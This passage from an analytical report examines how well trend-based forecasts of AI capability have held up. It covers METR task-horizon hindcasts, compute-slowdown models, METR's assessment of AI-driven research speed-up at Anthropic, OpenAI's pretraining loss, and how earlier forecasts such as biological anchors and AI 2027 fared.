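| Doubling every 7 months, damped at φ = 0.8 a year | 3.9 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months, straight | 4.9 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months, damped at φ = 0.8 a year | 7.9 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Doubling every 4 months, straight | 12 hours | 15.6 hours |
| METR's measurement | about 12 hours | at least 16 hours |

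The February 2026 measurement is for Claude Opus 4.6, and the April one is for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a larger Anthropic model. Extending METR's published trend to April 2026 gave a forecast that was too low by a factor of at least 2.8, and damping the trend increased that factor to at least 3.7. The measurements also exceeded the forecasts from Ge and colleagues' second model, which stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026.

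The starting growth rate affected the forecast much more than the damping parameter did. Over one year, damping with φ = 0.8 lowers a forecast that assumes a seven-month doubling time by only about a fifth, while switching to a four-month doubling time more than doubles it. METR's original report noted that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but that estimate rested on only six models, and *METR Time Horizons* calls it speculative. A later METR update confirmed the faster pace, with a doubling time of about three and a half months.

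Standard forecasting advice would have been to shrink the short-term trend towards the six-year average, because a trend based on six models is noisy. The *Golden Rule* checklist also recommends caution when short-term and long-term trends disagree. In this case the short-term trend was right, and caution would have produced a large error. The example shows that damping cannot correct a starting rate that is too low. But it is only one case, and an obvious one to pick in hindsight, so it doesn't establish that forecasters should generally trust the latest few points.

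The hindcast shows no sign of growth slowing, even when it starts from the right rate. The straight four-month trend closely matched both measurements, and the damped trend fell short of them. But the test covers only 13 months, so it couldn't detect a trend that will break in its third year.

### Limits of the task suite

METR's figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound, because it lies at the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks. Once the best models pass that limit, the chart no longer shows whether growth is slowing or accelerating. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR has since developed a broader index, the METR Capability Index (MCI).

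Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. In the discussion of the four trajectories, a statistician who works with METR estimated that people had completed only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks. For the others, METR estimated how long a person would need. The statistician recalled that when tasks had both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time.

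These errors affect the level of the horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could all be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were systematically slower or faster than typical experts. The growth rate could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. The available data are not enough to test this.

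A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimates how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises steadily with the logarithm of task length. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

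This can make steady or even accelerating progress look like a damped trend. According to besthub.dev, the horizon of Anthropic's models rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 90 minutes in March 2025 and 12 hours in March 2026. It grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, which would fit a φ of about 0.67. But on a log scale, roughly two-thirds of the first year's growth was between 4 and 30 minutes, where extra length adds little difficulty. Above 30 minutes, the horizon grew threefold in the first year and eightfold in the second. Using METR's first estimate of one hour for the middle model almost removes the apparent slowdown, even when growth below 30 minutes is included.

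Horizon estimates also depend on the required success rate. The analysis of the four trajectories found that METR's horizons for 80% success were about ten times too long, because tasks of equal length vary so much in difficulty. METR staff dispute the size of that gap. Whatever its size, correcting for it lowers the whole line without changing its slope much. If the horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold correction delays any given horizon by only about 13 months.

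### How a compute slowdown would affect capability

If training compute slows after 2027, as the costs and build times of large projects suggest it could, capability might slow with it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this link from two equations:

task horizon = F(A × C)

yearly increase in A ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

C is training compute, E is the compute developers use for experiments, and A measures the quality of algorithms. Doubling A is as useful as doubling C. F can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from economic research on growth. In it, more experiments lead to better algorithms. λ controls how much the experiments help, and β controls how much harder it gets to find new ideas as algorithms improve.

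To turn these equations into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues first work out how fast algorithms improve when compute grows at a constant rate. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β. This ratio rises when algorithms grow more slowly than λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute and falls when they grow faster, so their growth settles at that rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at recent growth rates this adjustment takes only months.

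The horizon then grows at a rate equal to the growth of training compute plus the growth of algorithms, multiplied by γ, the percentage increase in the horizon that comes from 1% more effective compute (A × C). If training and experimental compute grow together, this becomes:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If γ stays constant, the horizon's growth rate will remain proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of compute would then lengthen the horizon's doubling time from seven months to 14.

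A damped forecast for compute therefore implies a damped forecast for capability with the same φ. In the stepped slowdown sketched for training compute, compute grows about 400-fold over five years instead of 3,125-fold. The horizon would then grow as much in those five years as it would in 3.7 years without the slowdown.

Whitfill and colleagues used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to check whether γ is constant. Each family contains models of several sizes trained with nearly the same methods, so A stays fixed while C varies. The horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line on a log scale. A single slope for all the models and benchmarks explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for models trained with more or less data than was ideal for their size. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, which might mean that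 γ falls as compute grows. In that case, capability growth would slow even if compute growth didn't. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the check decisive because it covers only two families.

OpenAI projects that growth in its compute spending will slow from about 2028. Under that projection, the model implies that AI systems would complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the straight trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them happens after compute growth has slowed.

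The model assumes that algorithms improve only through experimental compute, so extra research labour, whether from people or AI, does not speed up progress. Whitfill and colleagues say the model stops applying once AI can drive progress without more compute. In an appendix, they add labour as a second input to research. The main result still holds if labour and compute slow down together, but a rapidly growing supply of AI labour could partly offset a compute slowdown.

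Later data fit the model poorly. Epoch AI still estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year, but the doubling time of the horizon has fallen from seven months to about four. For compute alone to explain this, its growth would have had to rise to about 17-fold a year. Something else must have changed, such as how developers used their compute, how good their algorithms were or how much AI helped them.

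The one-month milestone has also moved closer. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of full-time work requires about 3.4 doublings. That would take until mid-2027 if each doubling takes four months, or until spring 2028 if each takes seven. Either way, models would pass the milestone before OpenAI's projected slowdown had much effect, so the slowdown now matters mainly for longer tasks and for forecasts for the early 2030s.

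### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. A METR team equivalent to two or three full-time employees spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending in late October. The team held about 15 interviews with staff and studied Anthropic's own figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

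Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It relied mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

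When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. It offered two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress and make the estimate of 1.9 too high. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models, which would make Anthropic's figures more trustworthy.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. METR had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026), and it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

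Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR said much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

Public figures on AI's contribution are easier to find but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its 2024 level. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. If code output rose eightfold while the pace of progress doubled, that would suggest that writing code was only one of several constraints on research.

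METR compared the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it. This comparison can show that the pace has risen, but not that it is still rising, as it would be in a feedback loop that keeps accelerating. If the pace doubled once and then held steady, the right extrapolation would be a straight line at the new rate.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss contains the sharpest change of pace in any of these series. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text. A model that gave every correct token a 40% probability would have a loss of 0.92.

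When OpenAI tested its models on part of its own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

Cotra and Denain calculated a sevenfold speed-up by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's loss, which fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The ratio ranges from about 4 to 10 depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been nearly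 flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling.

The ratio is high partly because earlier progress was so slow. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026), then began to fall with GPT-5.3. If the loss fell from 0.91 in March 2023 to 0.76 by autumn 2026, it declined by an average of roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the slow rate and a quarter of the fast one.

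Some of the change could come from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small. Ord also noted that recent models train on more code, which would help them on a test made of code. Ivanov tested 19 models with downloadable weights in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* and found that the type of test text, such as code or web pages, made little difference. That weakens Ord's second objection, though OpenAI's models could behave differently.

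Ivanov's main result was that newer models scored higher on ECI than older models with the same loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models improved overall (95% range 35% to 75%). So even an accurate measure of loss may miss around half of the progress in capability.

Progress on the loss and on the broader measures has also sped up at different times. The ECI sped up in 2024 while OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. According to Techkoll, Kaplan attributes this to large-scale reinforcement learning, which greatly improved capability but barely changed the loss. In early 2026 the loss began to fall quickly, but neither the ECI nor METR's own index shows a break at that time.

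METR researchers have offered a hypothesis to explain the second mismatch. Benchmark scores can rise while the loss hardly changes if models get better at using extra output, such as a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way before 2026 and mainly through pretraining since then. If so, their overall capability has risen steadily, and the sudden fall in loss is not evidence that it is accelerating.

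The fall in loss does count against one part of the two-part S-curve, in which base models had already passed their fastest growth in November 2024. Pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than in the two years before, so the component that seemed to have levelled off had only paused. This is a general risk of fitting S-curves to short series, where a pause can look like a plateau.

### A catch-up or a lasting speed-up

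Each of these accelerations could instead have come from a developer catching up on something it had neglected. For OpenAI's loss, *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and released the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. OpenAI could then quickly train several larger models because it already had far more compute than its earlier base models had used.

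On this reading, the pace since February 2026 is a poor starting point for a forecast. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A developer with a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in about five months at the recent rate, or about a year and a half at the average rate since GPT-4.

In response to METR's assessment, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024, with later posts) separates the ECI record by company. The 2024 speed-up was mainly at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, which would make sense if Anthropic had adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI.

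OpenAI's speed-up was about as large as Anthropic's, even though the coding agents of 2024 were too weak to have helped OpenAI much. This is also a reason to doubt that agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, but not a strong one, because speed-ups of similar size can have different causes. METR's range for Anthropic is wide, and METR had internal evidence that nostalgebraist had not seen.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, offers a combination of the two explanations. METR's assessment argues against a single jump in capability at Anthropic with no change in the pace. A jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, fits the published points well. The jump would then reflect a bigger model, while the faster growth might come from using that model in research. A forecaster should keep the jump in the current level but leave it out of the trend.

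These explanations differ on whether the faster pace will last. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that a plausible cause of the speed-up is that developers were quickly raising reinforcement learning compute towards the amount used for pretraining. If this boost stopped soon, the whole speed-up would have moved the long-term trend forward by less than a year.

By April 2026 the horizon was at least 10 months ahead of the seven-month trend in the hindcast, and more than 14 months ahead if Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was only one hour. The shift is already about as large as in that scenario, or larger. It could still end, but it has lasted longer than a brief adjustment would.

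nostalgebraist's version allows the faster pace to continue, since OpenAI's ECI scores rose steadily after their break in 2024. In that case there was a single change in the growth rate and no continuing acceleration. For Anthropic's AECI, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. The readings lead to these forecasts:

| Reading | How to forecast | Points gained in one year | In two years |
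|---|---|---|---|
| The catch-up is over | Return to the old rate | 15 | 30 |
| The catch-up is fading | Damp towards the old rate (φ = 0.6) | 23 | 43 |
| The pace rose once and will stay up | Straight trend at the new rate | 29 | 58 |
| AI keeps speeding up research | Raise the rate by 20% a year (φ = 1.2) | 35 | 77 |

The fading and accelerating rates are invented for illustration. A damped forecast suits the catch-up reading, but its long-run rate should be the earlier pace of progress rather than zero. Damping from 29 points a year towards zero at φ = 0.6 would add only 28 points in two years, fewer than an immediate return to the earlier pace would add.

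A slowdown in compute growth would also affect capability differently under each reading. If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, Whitfill and colleagues' proportional link could return once developers have caught up, and capability growth would then slow too. If AI labour caused it, capability could keep growing quickly for some time after compute growth slowed.

OpenAI's benchmark scores offer a way to tell these explanations apart. The company adopted reasoning in 2024, so catching up on reasoning can't cause a second speed-up there. If AI now does much of the research, OpenAI's scores should start rising faster again. The ECI had no break in early 2026, which slightly favours the catch-up explanation, but the benefits of better research agents would take months to reach released models.

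## How earlier forecasts of AI growth turned out

Forecasts that AI spending or capability would level off have mostly been too low so far, while many forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were too high. The largest errors usually came from misjudging the current growth rate rather than the shape of the curve. But nearly all of these forecasts cover the same few years of one boom, so they provide very few independent tests of damping.

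### Cotra's levelling curves

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the compute required by comparison with the human brain and other biological processes, so the forecast became known as "biological anchors". The compute available depended on three curves, for spending, hardware and algorithms. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that each grew exponentially at first and then levelled off:

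| Curve | Growth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | $20 million in 2020, $80 million in 2021, $1 billion in 2025, then doubling about every two years | 1% of the largest economy's output |
| Hardware | Operations per dollar double every 2.5 years | A millionfold improvement |
| Algorithms | The compute needed for a given result halves every 2–3 years | A 10-fold to 100,000-fold improvement |

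Spending started below Cotra's forecast. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* puts the cost of GPT-3 at $4.6 million in 2020 and of GPT-4 at about $50 million in 2022. But Cotra's figures also covered unreleased models, which might have cost two to eight times as much as public ones.

For 2025, compute is easier to compare than cost. Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, so $1 billion would buy 4 × 10²⁶. Grok 4, the largest known run, used about 5 × 10²⁶. That is very accurate for a five-year forecast, but two errors may have cancelled out, because chips became cheaper than Cotra expected and the run may have cost less. A rough calculation from chip prices puts Grok 4's computing at only about $250 million. If costs had instead risen 3.5 times a year from GPT-4's $50 million, the largest run of 2025 would have cost about $2 billion, so Cotra's $1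 billion is between the two estimates.

Most of the damping in Cotra's path comes after 2025. From then on, compute would grow less than twofold a year and reach 16 to 23 times its 2025 level by 2030. Even a damped trend with φ = 0.8 would reach 76 times that level. Epoch AI's growth estimates suggest that compute is already rising faster than Cotra's path, but no developer has disclosed a training run large enough to confirm this.

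Cotra's forecast was most wrong about algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, algorithms improved about threefold a year, while Cotra had expected about 1.3-fold. Over six years, those rates compound to gains of roughly 700-fold and fivefold. Algorithms have already improved by more than the lowest limit Cotra set on their progress.

Cotra relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, but assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't optimise directly for something that doesn't exist yet. This adjustment resembled shrinkage towards a cautious average and made the error larger. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the one in the study.

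Cotra first put the median date for transformative AI at 2050, then moved it to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, which added the effect of AI speeding up research, gave 2043. When John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's version, the date moved to 2030.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) took part in a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, compared the superforecasters' answers with Cotra's assumptions.

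The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, with a 90% range of roughly $10 million to $70 million. OpenAI had already spent more than $35 million on GPT-4 in 2022. The median forecast for 2030 was $100 million, and the 95th percentile was $250 million. Grok 4 reached $250 million five years early, even on the lower estimate of its cost.

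In the forecasters' defence, they answered before ChatGPT appeared and before OpenAI had said much about GPT-4. But Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing, so OpenAI could already afford much larger training runs.

The superforecasters' answers for 2024 to 2050 imply that spending would double only every 8.4 years. In Cotra's model, their assumptions reduce the chance that transformative AI is affordable by 2050 from 46% to 20%, mostly because spending grows more slowly. The forecasters badly underestimated how much companies would build, as the International Energy Agency did in its solar projections.

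They came closer than Cotra on algorithms. Their forecasts for image recognition imply that the compute needed would halve every 1.6 years, but for language models it halved faster. In July 2022, Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, said that he and the crowd of forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU, benchmarks that test mathematics and general knowledge.

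### Forecasts that task horizons would slow

In 2025 and early 2026, several forum writers predicted that the task horizon would soon grow more slowly because the boost from reinforcement learning would run out. One writer in 2025 also expected compute growth to slow after 2026, and predicted that the horizon would pass one month between 2030 and 2032. Another, in early 2026, expected horizon growth to begin slowing that year and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027.

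METR had measured no slowdown by April 2026, when the best model reached the limit of METR's tasks. The ECI hasn't slowed since then either, so the prediction for 2026 looks wrong, though the one for 2027 could still come true.

The early-2026 writer also wrote that, without a slowdown, horizons would reach about six months in early 2028, long enough for AI to roughly double the speed of research at AI companies. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as before, though not entirely because of AI.

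Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research also expected slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025, but revised that view in spring 2026. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%, in part because several new models had beaten expectations. The models' time horizons also seemed about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. Greenblatt had expected them to be four times as long.

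### Straight extrapolations

METR's March 2025 paper extended its seven-month doubling time for AI task horizons in a straight line, which by the first half of 2029 reaches tasks that take one month of full-time work. By April 2026, actual horizons were 10 to 14 months ahead of that line. Extending the faster trend since 2024 was much more accurate, and put one-month tasks around the end of 2027.

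METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. Under deliberately cautious assumptions, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. It will be years before anyone can check that forecast.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed that progress would speed up. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. That was the single most likely year in the forecast, but the medians were later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of the writers called the scenario roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

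The group's curve bends upward because AI speeds up research and because each doubling of the task horizon should get easier once models can notice and fix their own mistakes. The forecasts also include some damping, since they allow for slower growth in compute.

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the medians of two of the writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland. The table gives their dates for AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, with later updates added:

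| Forecast published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| December 2025 – January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | A new model with less help from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in task horizons |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 (range across the group) | Same range | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

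The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, and attributes more of the change to better modelling than to new evidence. Some evidence had also pointed to later dates. Lifland had moved his forecast to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of a finding that AI tools could slow programmers down, and Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat behind the scenario.

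New measurements partly reversed this within about three months. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time of the task horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon needed to automate coding from three years to one, after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's assessment to infer that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That was five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large had been below 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. All the writers now expect AI that can replace every human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

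The group also extended the recent improvement in research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, in a straight line. This gave full automation of research by July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Their full model, which lets progress keep speeding up, gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold estimate. The higher starting rate therefore explains most of the change in the forecast, and further acceleration accounts for the remaining few months.

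That starting rate should arguably be lower, because METR's estimate was so uncertain. The model had given the measured result less than a 4% chance, so the true value may lie between the model's prediction and the measurement. The group's forecast moved later when they also required the model to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 times in May. But the model had underestimated progress before, so its low probability deserved only limited trust.

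### Forecasts that were too high

In one of the oldest forecasts in this field, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared trends in computing power with the capacity of the human brain and predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive by 2010, which was far too early. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used similar reasoning to predict it for the late 2020s, which now looks much more plausible. Even when computing power keeps growing, a forecaster can misjudge how much of it a given ability needs and get the date wrong by decades.

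The *AI 2027* scenario also overestimated progress in its first year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared its numerical forecasts with events and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026 they had raised that estimate to about 75%. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation hit $500 billion four months later than in the scenario.

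Some forecasts were too low and others too high. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. The task horizon at 80% reliability almost exactly matched the path the group's model implied, but fell well short of the group's published curve, which contained a mistake.

Respondents to a wider survey also guessed too high on some measures and too low on others. They expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* argues that the overshoot on benchmarks gives forecasters as a group little reason to change their views. It also notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores.

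Percentage scores are a clear case for damping because, unlike spending and task horizons, they have a fixed limit of 100%. As a score approaches 100%, the remaining problems are often harder or faulty, and each further point takes more work. A straight-line forecast of SWE-bench scores would therefore be too high even if the underlying ability kept improving at a constant rate.

Greenblatt had thought that very fast progress in 2025 was plausible. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes one version, in which the task horizon would have reached eight hours by August. The longest horizon METR had measured by that November was under three hours. Greenblatt responded by lowering the estimated probability of very early automation. Horizons then passed eight hours by February 2026, about six months later than in that scenario, and Greenblatt raised the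 estimate again. A forecaster who reacts strongly to each year's result can overestimate progress one year and underestimate it the next.

Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt defined the term more precisely and gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. Faster progress in 2026 has made it look less extreme, but little time remains.

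### How to score a hedge after the fact

A damped forecast can miss by a wide margin and still have been reasonable. A forecaster who gives fivefold annual growth an 80% chance of continuing each year will forecast 76 times today's level after five years, which is far too low if that growth continues throughout. But the forecaster also gave that outcome a 33% chance, so it would be unfair to judge the forecast by the 76 alone.

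A fairer test compares the probabilities that different forecasters gave to what happened. If the trend survives all five years:

| Assumed chance of survival each year | Probability given to five unbroken years |
|---|---|
| 98% | 90% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 55% | 5% |

The first forecaster beats the second by a factor of 2.8 (90% divided by 33%), which is only modest evidence against hedging. The second beats the third by a factor of 6.5. A hedged forecast does badly on this test when it gives very little probability to the trend continuing.

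The superforecasters underestimated spending. They gave only about a 5% chance that the largest training run would cost more than $70 million by the end of 2024, although GPT-4 had cost $50 million two years earlier. At 3.5-fold annual growth, the cost would have passed $70 million within about three months. Cotra gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030. If that happens, the forecast will have been poor but not ridiculous.

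Lifland's December 2025 forecast was better hedged. Its median date for fully automated coding was mid-2032, but Lifland put a 10% chance on mid-2027 or earlier and another 10% on a date after 2085. If coding is fully automated in early 2027, the median will look several years too late, even though Lifland allowed for that possibility. The forum forecasts of a slowdown are harder to judge because their writers gave the outcome they thought most likely but not the chance that they were wrong.

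Counting each of these forecasts as a separate test would also overstate the evidence. Suppose four people each gave an unbroken five-year trend a 33% chance, four others each gave it 90%, and the trend held. Multiplying the four comparisons together would favor the second group by 58 to 1. But if all eight were forecasting the same trend over the same years, there was only one outcome, and the evidence is still 2.8 to 1. The forecasts here differ in their dates and in what they measure, so together they provide somewhat more evidence than a single test, but far less than their number suggests.

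A sharp fall in AI investment in 2027 would change many of these scores. Cotra's spending path for the late 2020s and the forum forecasts of a slowdown would look much more accurate, and the AI Futures Project's latest dates would probably look too early.
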